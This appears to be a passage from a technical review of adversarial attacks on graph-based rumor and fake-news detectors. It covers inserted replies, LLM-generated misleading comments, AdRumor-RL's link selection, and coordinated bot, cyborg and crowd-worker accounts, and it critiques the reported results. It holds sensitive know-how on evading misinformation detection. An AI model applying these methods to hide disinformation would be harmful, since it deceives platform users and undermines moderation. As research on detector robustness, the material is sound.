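Yang and colleagues describe their detector as more robust, but they never test it on disguised posts, so none of these figures measures accuracy under attack. Their results show that training against disguises improves accuracy on ordinary posts. The gain over using only the original graph is 3.0 points on Weibo and 2.3 on Twitter, or about 20 and 27 test posts.

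Restricting the attacker to plausible edits accounts for nearly all of this gain. Gosch and colleagues found something similar when they limited the changes per node, since unrestricted attacks taught their model to ignore the graph. But the matrix $M$ depends on which posts are rumors, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how they fill it in for test posts, whose labels the detector is supposed to predict. If they used the true labels, some of the gain could come from leaking those labels to the detector.

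### Adding a comment or rewriting one

An edge flip adds or removes a link between existing nodes. Rewriting a comment changes only the features of that comment's node. Posting a new comment adds a node, with features taken from its text, and a link to the message it replies to.

Normally, only the person who wrote a post or comment can rewrite it. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion study this kind of edit in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, using a language model to rephrase text under a realistic limit on queries to the classifier. Anyone who can reply to a message can add a comment, even if the person who posted the message has no part in the attack.

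Song, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary-Aware Rumor Detection*, built an attacker that adds one reply to a discussion and chooses its words and position. In one example, the detector's estimated probability that the original post was a rumor ranged from 30% to 70% depending on which message the reply answered.

Their detector assigns one label to a whole discussion. It encodes the text of each message, passes the results through a GCN along the reply links, and averages over all the messages. A reply anywhere in the discussion can therefore affect the label, whereas in a two-layer node classifier a reply must be within two steps of the post to affect the post's label.

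Words and positions are discrete choices, which gradients can't handle directly. So Song and colleagues give the detector the vectors that the reply generator produces just before it picks words. They also treat the reply as partly linked to every existing message, much as PR-BCD uses fractional edges. The generator then learns to make the detector give the wrong label, with a penalty for text that looks unlike real replies. This white-box attack can make rumors look true and true stories look like rumors.

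The table shows accuracy before and after the extra reply, and after Song and colleagues retrained the detector on attacked discussions.

| Dataset | No attack | One added reply | Retrained, one added reply | Retrained, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 93.5% | 71.1% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Twitter16 | 90.2% | 59.8% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Pheme | 84.8% | 74.9% | 82.5% | 83.9% |

About 75% of the posts in Twitter15 and Twitter16 are rumors, so under attack the detector did worse than one that labels every post a rumor. Discussions average about 28 messages in Twitter15, 23 in Twitter16 and 18 in Pheme, so a single reply makes up the largest share of a discussion in Pheme, yet it did the least damage there. Song and colleagues attribute this to Pheme's larger size, which gives the detector more to learn from.

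The published success rates overstate the damage. Song and colleagues report a 25.1% success rate for Pheme, but this counts every post the detector mislabels under attack, including the 15.2% it already mislabeled before the attack. The attack reduces the number of correctly labeled posts by about 12%.

The detector recovers after retraining on the attacker's replies, but the attacker is not then retrained against the improved detector. A new attacker trained against it might find other weaknesses. Some of the successful replies were very simple, such as one saying that a rumor was "not a false alarm", so the original detector may have relied on obvious phrases.

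### Comments written by language models

Later attacks use a general-purpose language model to write the text. In *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier work for assuming that attackers can modify user data or see inside the detector. Their attack only adds messages to a discussion.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SINCon*, used this attack to test a defense. A language model (GPT-3.5-turbo in the experiments) writes a reply and rewrites it if it is too similar to the original post. The attack then links the reply to an influential message, with influence measured by how many links the message and its neighbors have. It repeats these steps until the detector labels the rumor as genuine or the attack reaches its limit, which was 50 messages per discussion in the experiments.

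The table shows accuracy for three GNN detectors when the attacker plans the messages against the same type of detector.

| Detector | Dataset | No attack | Attack | Attack, with SINCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN | Twitter | 89.8% | 76.0% | 88.3% |
| BiGCN | Weibo | 91.4% | 64.6% | 87.0% |
| GACL | Twitter | 87.5% | 53.5% | 82.5% |
| GACL | Weibo | 92.0% | 49.3% | 85.4% |
| GARD | Twitter | 89.2% | 68.5% | 77.1% |
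| GARD | Weibo | 93.1% | 71.9% | 82.3% |

SINCon makes a detector depend less on a few influential messages. During training, it creates two versions of each discussion, one with the most influential 10% of messages hidden and one with the least influential 10% hidden, and trains the detector to represent them similarly. This lowers accuracy on clean discussions by about 1.4 points. The benefit varies widely, and GARD on Twitter regains less than half of what it lost.

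Results also depend on which detector the attacker uses as a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues found that messages planned against BiGCN lowered GARD's accuracy on Weibo only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Messages planned against GARD reduced BiGCN's accuracy to 56.5%, below the 64.6% from messages planned against BiGCN itself. The stopping rule may explain this, because the attacker keeps posting when the surrogate is hard to fool, and the extra messages do more damage to a weaker detector.

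Detectors that don't use reply links are vulnerable too. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) had three language models write comments that distort facts, confuse the logic or manipulate emotions. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The F1 of dEFEND, an established detector that reads articles together with their comments, fell from 0.902 to 0.727 on the Weibo16 dataset, from 0.884 to 0.557 on Weibo20, and from 0.648 to 0.407 on the English RumourEval-19. Qwen2.5-32B, a language model used as a detector, fell further on Weibo16, from 0.831 to 0.282. Tong and colleagues' own detector fell from 0.955 to 0.792 on the same dataset, then recovered to 0.945 after training that focused on whichever type of comment was fooling it most.

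Emotional comments worked best, with an average success rate of 28.3%, compared with 24.1% for confused logic and 20.6% for distorted facts. These rates are probably inflated. Tong and colleagues define success as turning a correct prediction into a wrong one, but they report a success rate of 14.5% with no malicious comments and 28.7% with three. The 14.5% presumably consists of ordinary mistakes, in which case the comments caused only about half of the 28.7%. The English test set has only 55 posts, and all the malicious comments are synthetic.

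### What each kind of link costs

The abstract of *Rumor Detection with a novel graph neural network approach* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes using a greedy attack to compare how hard it is to fool a detector by changing the graph, adding comments, or doing both. It concludes that patterns of user behavior are hard to subvert. The body of the paper describes no such attack and reports no results from one. It also uses two different names for the detector. The conclusion may be right, but the paper provides no evidence for it.

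The other studies at least show which resources limit an attacker. Reposting is limited by the number of accounts, because a second repost by the same user adds no new edge. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (Zeng, Peng and Li, 2025) therefore sets its budget as a number of controlled users. Lyu and colleagues' 2022 attack also relies entirely on new user-message links. Accounts also become less useful with use, since under Yang and colleagues' definition, a good user who reposts a single rumor becomes a bad one.

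Comments don't have this limit, since one account can reply many times and each reply is a new node. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) pointed out that attackers can mislead a detector by posting comments on news articles, without controlling the articles themselves. Language models have also made comments easier to write. The main risk is exposure, because a comment has to be public to work, and readers can dispute or report it.

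How hard it is to add a user-user link depends on how the graph treats the direction of follows. Anyone can follow a celebrity, but few people can get a celebrity to follow them back. Yang and colleagues ignore direction, so an attacker can create a link just by following someone. Wang and Gong's Twitter graph links only users who follow each other, which makes a link to a stranger much harder to get. A platform could therefore make this disguise harder by building its graph only from mutual follows.

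If the platform lets authors delete comments on their posts, an attacker can remove an opposing comment with one click. Otherwise, the attacker has to take over the commenter's account or persuade the platform to remove the comment. The attacker also can't delete more opposing comments than exist, but can always add more supportive ones.

An edit that is easy to make can still have little effect. Posts in Yang and colleagues' Weibo data have about 376 comments on average. In an R-GCN, which averages users and comments separately, one new repost can give the attacker a third of a rumor's user average, but a third of the comment average would take 188 replies. On Twitter, where posts in the same study have about 17 comments, nine replies would be enough. Comments are therefore most useful to an attacker before a discussion has grown, and a few well-chosen accounts are more useful afterward.

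## Hiding a set of rumors from a ranking detector: AdRumor-RL

Someone who runs hundreds of accounts usually has many rumors to protect, and a repost that hides one rumor can expose another. Lyu and colleagues designed their 2022 attack, AdRumor-RL, to account for this. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to choose which controlled users should repost which controlled messages. A revised version appeared at the IJCNN conference in 2023.

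The main detector in the experiments is an R-GCN that uses the graph's links and ignores the text. It ranks messages by their probability of being a rumor, and the platform removes those at the top. Lyu and colleagues randomly picked 20% of the authors in the detector's training data. The attacker controls these authors and their messages, and targets every rumor among the messages. That gives 213 targets on Weibo, 171 on Twitter and 180 on Pheme, a collection of online discussions about breaking news.

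The attacker can only add links between a controlled user and a controlled message. The training data is 70% of each dataset, so on Weibo the attacker should control about 340 users and 470 messages, which form roughly 160,000 pairs, or 0.3% of all pairs in the graph.

### The ranking objective

The attacker wants influential rumors to rank low, and so tries to minimize

$$J = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{Z}, \qquad c_i = \frac{w_i}{\log(f(v_i)+1)}$$

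Here $n$ is the number of targets, $c_i$ is the amount that target $v_i$ contributes, and $f(v_i)$ is that target's rank, where rank 1 is the most suspicious. The weight $w_i$ measures the target's influence. It starts from the highest PageRank score among the users who posted or reposted the message and grows with the number of reposts and comments. $Z$ scales the result to between 0 and 1. The formula adapts NDCG, a standard measure of how well a search engine ranks relevant results near the top.

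Suppose a platform has three messages: a target rumor A with influence 5, a target rumor B with influence 1, and an ordinary message N. The table shows five possible rankings, with the most suspicious message first. The last column shows which target the attacker loses if the platform removes only the top message.

| Ranking | Sum before scaling | $J$ | Target lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, N | 5.63 | 1.00 | A |
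| B, A, N | 4.15 | 0.74 | B |
| N, A, B | 3.65 | 0.65 | none |
| B, N, A | 3.50 | 0.62 | B |
| N, B, A | 3.13 | 0.56 | none |

With logarithms to base 2, A contributes 5 to the sum at rank 1, 3.15 at rank 2 and 2.5 at rank 3. The ranking B, N, A has a lower $J$ than N, A, B, although the attacker loses a rumor in the first and nothing in the second. Minimizing $J$ therefore does not always save the most rumors, or even the most influence.

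A cut-off would fix this by counting only the targets that the platform would remove. Lyu and colleagues describe one, at rank $m$ in the preprint and rank $\kappa$ in the conference version. They write that targets ranked beyond the cut-off contribute nothing, but the printed formula appears to do the opposite. It multiplies each term by $\mathbf{1}[f(v_i) > \kappa]$, which keeps only those targets and drops the ones at the top. An attacker who minimized this version could lower $J$ by pushing rumors into the ranks that the platform removes, so the inequality is probably a misprint.

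The conference experiments set $\kappa = 0$, which makes the printed factor 1 for every target. All targets then count regardless of rank, and the results don't show how many rumors escaped removal.

### How targets interfere with each other

In a ranking, one message can fall only if another rises. If the platform always removes the top 100 messages, pushing a rumor from rank 50 out of the top 100 moves the message at rank 101 into it, and that message may be another target. This happens even if the graph has no path between the two. The attacker would rather have ordinary messages move up, which Lyu and colleagues call "camouflaging messages", because they don't count in $J$. A successful attack then causes the platform to remove someone's genuine post.

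A platform could avoid this dependency by removing every message whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold. A drop in one rumor's rank would then not, by itself, affect whether the others are removed, but the platform would find it harder to control how many messages it removes.

Targets also affect each other through the graph, because suspicion spreads along a new link. The earlier toy classifier averages suspicion scores twice and labels a message a rumor if it ends above 0.5. Rumor A scores 0.9 and its author scores 0.7, so A ends at 0.80. Elsewhere in the graph, a trustworthy-looking user who scores 0.3 has posted rumor B, which scores 0.6 and ends at 0.45, below the threshold. The attacker controls this user and has them repost A.

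The repost lowers A's score to 0.68, which is still high enough for A to count as a rumor. It also raises the user's own score, which in turn raises rumor B's score from 0.45 to 0.53 and exposes B. If the same user had posted an ordinary message scored 0.1 instead of rumor B, the repost would have lowered A's score further, to 0.62, without raising any other target's score.

A case study in the conference paper fits the same logic. For one successful step on Weibo, Lyu and colleagues tried every allowed link between the two parts of the graph that AdRumor-RL had selected. The link AdRumor-RL chose, which joined a highly suspicious rumor to a user with few other target rumors nearby, ranked first. Linking that rumor to a user with more targets nearby ranked tenth.

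AdRumor-RL measures how many other targets lie near each possible link and how suspicious they are. It also allows a link from a rumor's author to an ordinary message, which can help the rumor indirectly. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe it poorly when they write that earlier attacks, including AdRumor-RL, mainly connect malicious accounts to individual targets and neglect the relationships around them.

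### How AdRumor-RL chooses links

The Weibo graph consists of 2,392 separate connected pieces, which Lyu and colleagues call subgraphs. They have only about four nodes each on average, typically an author with a message or two and some comments. AdRumor-RL uses this structure to avoid scoring every possible link:

1. Describe each subgraph with a list of features.
2. Choose two subgraphs, one that contains a target rumor and one that contains a controlled node. They can be the same subgraph.
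3. Describe the nodes in both, and choose a controlled user and a controlled message to link.
4. Add the link, run the detector again, and record how much $J$ fell.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then update the attack policy and start again from the clean graph.

One pass through the whole budget is called an episode, and the experiments use 1,000 of them.

The features are human-readable. Some describe structure, such as the number of nodes or links, and others measure the share of messages that are rumors or the influence of users and messages. "Attack potential" features cover dependencies in the graph: how suspicious the target rumors are, how many links the attacker has already added nearby, and how many other targets are close. The last group contains the probabilities of nearby camouflaging messages, because an ordinary message is more likely to swap places with a target in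 the ranking if their probabilities are almost the same.

AdRumor-RL scores each choice with a weighted sum of its features, plus a bonus for unfamiliar choices:

$$x^\top\theta + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}$$

The vector $x$ contains the features of the two subgraphs or two nodes, and $\theta$ contains the learned weights. The matrix $A$ summarizes the choices that AdRumor-RL has tried so far, so the square root is large when $x$ is unlike any of them. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much AdRumor-RL explores. The method, LinUCB, comes from research on recommending news articles. AdRumor-RL keeps one set of weights for choosing subgraphs and another for choosing nodes.

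A linear formula lets a defender see which features the attack relies on. Lyu and colleagues (2024) list the most important features for a five-link attack on Weibo. For the subgraph with the target rumor, the most important is the highest rumor probability among its targets. For the other subgraph, six of the top eight describe the influence of its users or authors. Individual weights may be misleading, though, because the minimum, average and maximum influence in a four-node subgraph are closely related, and a linear model can divide the weight among them almost arbitrarily.

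The attack became far less effective when Lyu and colleagues replaced the hand-made features with vectors learned by a GNN of the same type as the detector.

### Giving each link its own reward

The attacker cares about the total fall in $J$ after the last link. If AdRumor-RL credited that total to every link in the episode, it would undervalue the useful early links and overvalue the late ones. Instead, each link gets the change that it caused:

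$$\Delta J(t) = J(t-1) - J(t)$$

After rescaling this reward, AdRumor-RL subtracts the average reward at the same step across episodes. Early links usually do more damage than late ones because the attacker can start with the most valuable targets. If the average reward is 0.5 for the first link and 0.05 for the sixtieth, then a reward of 0.4 is poor for a first link and a reward of 0.1 is good for a sixtieth. Subtracting a single overall average, say 0.2, would make that first link look like a good choice and that sixtieth link look like a bad one.

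Lyu and colleagues prove that subtracting each step's average reward never increases the variance of the rewards. This removes exactly the variance that comes from differences between the step averages. With less noise in the rewards, the weights can settle after fewer episodes.

When links are credited this way, a link that does little by itself gets no credit for setting up a more damaging one. AdRumor-RL therefore learns to predict each link's immediate effect, which makes it closer to a well-informed greedy rule than to a planner.

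### Results on three datasets

The table gives the results for the graph-only R-GCN in units of 0.01 of $J$. The last two columns show how far $J$ fell, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Targets | Added links | $J$ before attack | Fall, best simple rule | Fall, AdRumor-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 213 | 20 | 58.70 | 2.30 | 2.51 |
| Weibo | 213 | 80 | 58.70 | 3.98 | 5.48 |
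| Twitter | 171 | 30 | 63.49 | 19.23 | 25.17 |
| Pheme | 180 | 60 | 45.14 | 7.38 | 10.79 |

The Weibo and Twitter rows come from the preprint. The conference version drops Twitter, adds Pheme, and reports 4.04 instead of 3.98 for the best rule on Weibo. AdRumor-RL lowers the objective by about 40% on Twitter and 24% on Pheme, but by only 9% on Weibo, even with 80 links.

The conference version also tests five detectors that use the messages' text. In the next table, "best rival" is the strongest of the other attacks, which include simple rules, a version of GC-RWCS that picks target rumors, and an adaptation of the reinforcement-learning attack from Dai and colleagues. The budget is 80 links on Weibo and 60 on Pheme.

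| Detector | Weibo, best rival | Weibo, AdRumor-RL | Pheme, best rival | Pheme, AdRumor-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.13 | 8.95 | 0.64 | 2.45 |
| GAT | 5.87 | 10.13 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| GraphSAGE | 7.58 | 9.49 | 3.05 | 3.36 |
| R-GCN | 2.11 | 4.83 | 2.72 | 4.52 |
| CGAT | 2.05 | 11.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| R-GCN, graph only | 4.04 | 5.48 | 7.38 | 10.79 |

GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbor, and GraphSAGE is one that processes a node's own vector separately from its neighbors'. CGAT is the detector that Yang and colleagues trained against simulated disguises, but the version tested here includes only the part that processes the graph. AdRumor-RL lowered CGAT's objective more than any other detector's on Weibo, but barely affected it on Pheme. Training against disguises therefore didn't reliably protect CGAT from a different attacker, although the full detector,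 which has a separate text component, might have done better.

### Why Weibo moves so little

Part of the explanation is that $J$ can't fall very far when there are many targets. Suppose all 213 Weibo targets have the same influence and the ranking contains all 3,387 messages. $J$ is 1 if the targets fill the top 213 places, and still about 0.50 if they fill the bottom 213, where no platform would look for rumors. The logarithm grows so slowly that a rumor at rank 3,000 contributes more than half as much as one at rank 100.

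Real rumors differ in influence, which lowers this floor because one very influential rumor at the top can account for much of the total. On Twitter, $J$ fell by 40% even though 30 links can directly touch at most 30 of the 171 targets, so a few influential rumors probably accounted for much of $J$. If influence is spread more evenly on Weibo, hiding any one rumor there would change $J$ less.

The Weibo budget is also small for the number of targets. Twenty links can directly touch at most 9% of them, and 80 links at most 38%. Extra links also have less effect, as AdRumor-RL's fall averages 0.13 per link for the first 20 links but only about 0.05 per link for the next 60.

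The attack looks much stronger by a different measure. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues ran AdRumor-RL against a GCN on the same Weibo graph and added up how much the targets' rumor probabilities fell. With 20 links, the total was 19.85, which is equivalent to lowering the probability from 1 to 0 for almost one rumor per link. That figure comes only from the best one to three attack runs. In the conference experiments, 80 links lowered the ranking objective $J$ for a GCN by 14%. The two GCNs may have been trained differently, but a small change in $J$ can correspond to a large change in the classifier's output.

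The detector's accuracy is another possible explanation for the small change on Weibo, but results from the other detectors don't fit it well. The graph-only R-GCN labels 98% of its Weibo training messages correctly, compared with 79% on Pheme. A Weibo rumor that becomes slightly less suspicious will therefore mostly change places with other rumors, about one in five of which are also targets. On Pheme, ordinary messages are more likely to be close by in the ranking. However, GraphSAGE labels 100% of its Weibo training messages correctly, and AdRumor-RL still lowered its objective by 9.49. The attack also had a larger effect on Weibo than on Pheme for all five detectors that use text, so Weibo isn't simply a harder dataset to attack.

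### Why simple rules come close

With 20 links on Weibo, the best simple rule achieved 92% of AdRumor-RL's effect. With 80 links it achieved 73%, and on Twitter 76%.

DCG is the strongest rule in most of the conference tests. It picks the target with the largest value of $w_i/\log(f(v_i)+1)$, then links it to a random user who has posted no target rumors. A variant links the rumor's author to a random non-rumor instead, and the reported results are for whichever version did better. Since $J$ is a sum of these values, the rule always attacks the largest term. AdRumor-RL's rewards also favor the largest immediate fall in $J$, so the two methods should often attack the same rumor first.

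The rule chooses the other end of the link at random, so it ignores both kinds of interference. This probably matters less for the first few links, while the attacker still has very influential rumors at the top of the ranking. Later, each link gains less, and the harm to other targets can cancel a larger share of that gain. The Weibo results fit this explanation. Between 20 and 80 links, the rule's total rose by 1.68 and AdRumor-RL's by 2.97.

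DCG requires the detector's ranking, and rules that lack this information can do much worse. In the 2024 experiment with 20 links, a rule that used only PageRank and the labels of users and messages reached 5.45, compared with AdRumor-RL's 19.85. Much of the benefit of a sophisticated attack may therefore come from access to the detector's output, and an attacker who has that access can get a good part of the benefit from one line of arithmetic.

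### What the attacker has to see

AdRumor-RL is a black-box attack because it never uses the detector's parameters. It can edit only a small set of links, but it needs a lot of information. To compute each reward, the attacker needs the new rank of every target. The features also require rumor probabilities for ordinary messages, the labels of messages in the selected subgraphs, and PageRank scores from the whole network of users. Lyu and colleagues (2024) class the attack as high-cost because it assumes complete knowledge of the features.

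Learning also takes many trials. With 80 links per episode, 1,000 episodes require the detector to score about 80,000 altered graphs. That is fewer than EvA's half a million, but an attacker on a real platform can't add 80 reposts, read the ranking and delete them all 1,000 times without drawing attention, so the attacker would need a private copy of both the detector and the graph. Repeating the attack would take fewer trials if weights learned on one graph worked on another, but the experiments don't test this.

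The simulation also leaves out the user-user links that a real repost would create, adding only the user-message link. Those user-user links could help hide the rumor, but they would also create more paths for suspicion to spread to the user's other messages.

### Testing on the detector's own training messages

All the targets come from the detector's training data. Lyu and colleagues justify this by saying that reinforcement learning learns from experience, but it makes the results harder to apply to a platform, which already has labels for its training messages and does not need to rank them. If a labeled message gained suspicious reposts, the platform could keep the label and ignore the links, much like the defender in Gosch and colleagues' proof who stores the clean graph.

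The graph-only R-GCN's accuracy also falls on new messages, from 97.9% in training to 66.5% in testing on Weibo and from 79.1% to 70.5% on Pheme. Labeling every message a non-rumor would score about 55% on Weibo and about 66% on Pheme. Only 58% of the new Weibo messages that the R-GCN labels as rumors are rumors, compared with 98% in training.

This could make attacks on new rumors either easier or harder than the results suggest. A target would have more ordinary messages to swap places with if many already ranked among the rumors. But many new rumors would rank low without any attack, leaving the attacker less to gain. The learned weights might also fit the detector's memorization of particular messages rather than a weakness that new messages share. Testing the attack on held-out messages and reporting how many targets leave the removal zone and how many genuine posts enter it would give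 a platform a better idea of the risk.

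## Fake news shared by three kinds of controlled account

AdRumor-RL treats every controlled user alike. But a new bot costs much less than the account of someone with a long record of sharing real news, and the bot probably does less to make a fake story look trustworthy. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, therefore split the attacker's accounts into three types with separate budgets. The attacker tries to make a detector mislabel a set of news posts, and can only do so by making the accounts share more posts. Later, *RoBCtrl* also used several cooperating agents, but to protect bots from detection instead of posts.

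### Two budgets

The graph's nodes are users and news posts, and an edge means that a user shared a post. The graph comes from Twitter data on stories checked by two fact-checking sites, Politifact and Gossipcop.

| | Politifact | Gossipcop |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 276,277 | 565,660 |
| News posts | 581 | 10,333 |
| Shares | 1,074,890 | 3,084,931 |
| Target posts | 62 | 1,547 |
| Controlled accounts | 170 | 1,600 |
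| New shares allowed | 350 | 3,000 |

The attacker sees the whole graph, including every post's label, but controls only 0.06% of the users on Politifact and 0.28% on Gossipcop. The objective is to choose a set of controlled users $U_c$ and a set of new shares $E_a$ that cause as many mistakes as possible:

$$\max_{U_c,\,E_a} \sum_{v \in O} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_v \neq y_v] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |U_c| \le \Delta_u, \quad |E_a| \le \Delta_e$$

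$\Delta_e$ limits the total number of new shares, and $\Delta_u$ limits how many of them can go to any one post, because a second share of that post by the same account adds no edge.

The attacker needs to control only one end of an edge, here the user, as under Zügner and colleagues' rule. The attacker is not allowed to delete shares, because the platform may still have a record of them. In this grey-box attack, the attacker knows which type of GNN the platform uses but not its parameters, and trains a surrogate of the same type.

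Wang and colleagues left out detectors that model how a single post spreads from user to user, because they thought an attacker would need many accounts to fool them and simple outlier checks would catch the attempt. They chose the user-post graph partly because it is easier to manipulate, so their results don't show that GNN detectors in general are this vulnerable.

### Bots, cyborgs and crowd workers

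No one in the experiments bought any accounts. Wang and colleagues picked real users from the data to stand in for each type:

| Type | Sharing history | Accounts, Politifact | Accounts, Gossipcop | New shares per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | one post | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cyborg | more than 10 posts | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Crowd worker | more than 20 posts, all real news | 20 | 100 | 5 |

A cyborg is an account registered by a person and partly run by software. A crowd worker is a person paid for each campaign. Wang and colleagues describe bots as cheap and crowd workers as expensive, but their objective contains no prices. The cost differences appear only in the number of accounts of each type, whereas Wang and Gong gave every edit a cost. If a crowd worker cost 100 times as much as a bot, the best mix of accounts could be quite different, and this attack would not find it.

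The simulation also keeps each user's features fixed. These features summarize the text of the user's past tweets, so a few new shares should barely change them for an established account but might change them a lot for a new bot with almost no history.

### How the agents coordinate

Each account type has its own agent, a program that learns which of its accounts should share which posts. The method is called multi-agent reinforcement learning, and it works as follows:

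1. All three agents receive the current graph and the surrogate.
2. Each agent proposes shares for its own accounts.
3. A central controller combines the proposals in a fixed proportion and adds the shares to the graph.
4. The surrogate labels the target posts again. Every agent receives the same reward for each target, 1 if the surrogate mislabels it and −1 if not.
5. The agents update their estimates and try again.

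An agent ranks the possible shares by their Q-values. The Q-value of a share is the predicted total reward from making it now and choosing the best shares afterward:

$$Q^i(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^i(s', a')$$

Here $s$ is the current graph, $a$ is a share, $s'$ is the graph after the share, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. A two-layer GraphSAGE turns the user and the post into vectors. Each vector goes through a small learned layer, and the dot product of the two outputs is the estimated Q-value. Wang and colleagues built this on the code from Dai and colleagues' 2018 attack.

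The only links between the agents are the shared graph, the shared reward and the controller's fixed proportion, which Wang and colleagues call a simple heuristic. The reward is also coarse because it ignores progress that doesn't change a label. AdRumor-RL, by contrast, would reward each share that pushed the post down the ranking.

### Success rates on fake news

The table shows the proportion of fake target posts that each detector mislabeled, using figures from the conference version. Wang and colleagues describe all of these attacks as indirect, meaning that an account that has already shared the target post shares other posts to look trustworthy.

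| Attack | Politifact GAT | Politifact GCN | Politifact GraphSAGE | Gossipcop GAT | Gossipcop GCN | Gossipcop GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shares | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Random new accounts | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Bots only | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Cyborgs only | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Crowd workers only | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
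| All three | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The coordinated attack has the highest success rate in every column. It fooled the GCN on 92% of the Politifact targets, compared with 45% for random shares. Against the other two detectors, it failed on about two thirds of the targets or more. Wang and colleagues also report percentage improvements over random shares, but these can't be compared between datasets because the Politifact percentages are relative to the attack's rate and the Gossipcop percentages are relative to the random-share rate.

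These rates include any targets that the detector would have mislabeled without an attack, a problem that also affected the results of Song and colleagues. Before the attack, the three detectors mislabeled between 12% and 20% of posts overall. Wang and colleagues don't report the error rate on the fake targets alone, but it must sometimes have been lower, since random shares against GAT on Gossipcop left only 6% of them mislabeled. The paper also describes no detector other than the surrogate, so the rates seem to show how well the attack fools the model it trained against.

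The GAT result may depend on an easy set of targets. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues write that the success rate on Politifact rose from 0.18 to 0.33 for posts that the detector scored between 0.5 and 0.7. The table gives the same 0.33 as the overall rate, so the table's figure may cover only these posts, which are near the decision boundary.

It is also unclear how much coordination helps. If each single-type attacker kept only its own budget, it could make 100 or 150 shares on Politifact, while the combined attacker could make 350. The two versions of the paper also differ on the results for the GCN on Politifact. The conference version reports 0.42, 0.38 and 0.64 for the three types alone, and the preprint reports 0.82, 0.91 and 0.86. Both report 0.92 for the combined attack, which therefore beats the best single type by 0.28 in the conference version and by 0.01 in the preprint.

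The same attack can cause real news to be classified as fake. On Gossipcop, the GCN mislabeled 89% of the real news posts under attack. On Politifact, it mislabeled only 31%, slightly below the 33% it mislabeled with random shares.

### Why the GCN is weakest

Wang and colleagues attribute the GCN's weakness to its low breakdown point, citing *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021). The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far. It is about one half for a median, but only $1/(n+1)$ for a weighted mean over $n$ neighbors, the lowest possible value, because one sufficiently extreme neighbor can shift the mean by any amount. An indirect attack exploits this weakness twice, first corrupting a neighbor's average and then, through that neighbor, the target's.

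This can't be the whole explanation, because GraphSAGE often uses a mean too and did much better. Attackers on a social network also can't create arbitrarily extreme neighbors, because the accounts they control have ordinary features. If they could, one share would be enough to hide a story that 1,000 people had already shared.

A more likely reason is that the models give different weight to the post itself. GraphSAGE keeps the post's own vector separate from its neighbors' vectors, so the text still counts however many accounts share it. GAT can learn to give an unusual neighbor less weight, but a GCN's neighbor weights are fixed.

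Those fixed weights are also larger for accounts with short histories. Suppose a post has eight sharers after the attack, so that $d = 9$ with the link to itself. The post's own vector gets a weight of 1/9, or 0.11. A bot that now has two shares ($d = 3$) gets $1/\sqrt{27}$, or 0.19, and a crowd worker with 24 shares ($d = 25$) gets $1/\sqrt{225}$, or 0.07. The bot's single share counts almost three times as much as the crowd worker's, and more than the text of the story. A GCN therefore gives bots more influence than the label "low influence" suggests. A crowd worker can still be the better choice, because by the second layer its vector includes information from more than 20 real stories.

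### Posts with many shares

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues grouped fake posts by their number of shares and attacked them using only crowd workers, 10 on Politifact and 50 on Gossipcop.

| Shares of the post | Politifact GAT | Politifact GCN | Politifact GraphSAGE | Gossipcop GAT | Gossipcop GCN | Gossipcop GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
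| 10 to 99 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 100 or more | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Averaging explains most of this. When all 10 crowd workers share a post, they make up two thirds of its sharers if it already had five, but 9% if it already had 100. The average Politifact post has about 1,850 shares, so hiding a typical widely shared story would take far more accounts than the attacker has. Detectors probably also make more mistakes on posts with few shares even without an attack, which would exaggerate the pattern.

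A story is therefore easiest to hide just after someone posts it, which is also when hiding it helps the attacker most. In a summary of the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Wang (2023) warned that news that has received little attention could be an easy target.

GAT's success rate fell less than the others between the first two groups, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its attention mechanism. On Politifact it fell by only 2 points, but with 62 targets in total, a single post in one of these groups could easily change the rate by more than that.

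### Direct and indirect attacks

Wang and colleagues also tested direct attacks, in which a controlled account shares the target post itself. They used fake posts with fewer than 10 shares and accounts whose shared news was less than 20% fake.

| Detector | Politifact, direct | Politifact, indirect | Gossipcop, direct | Gossipcop, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
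| GCN | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

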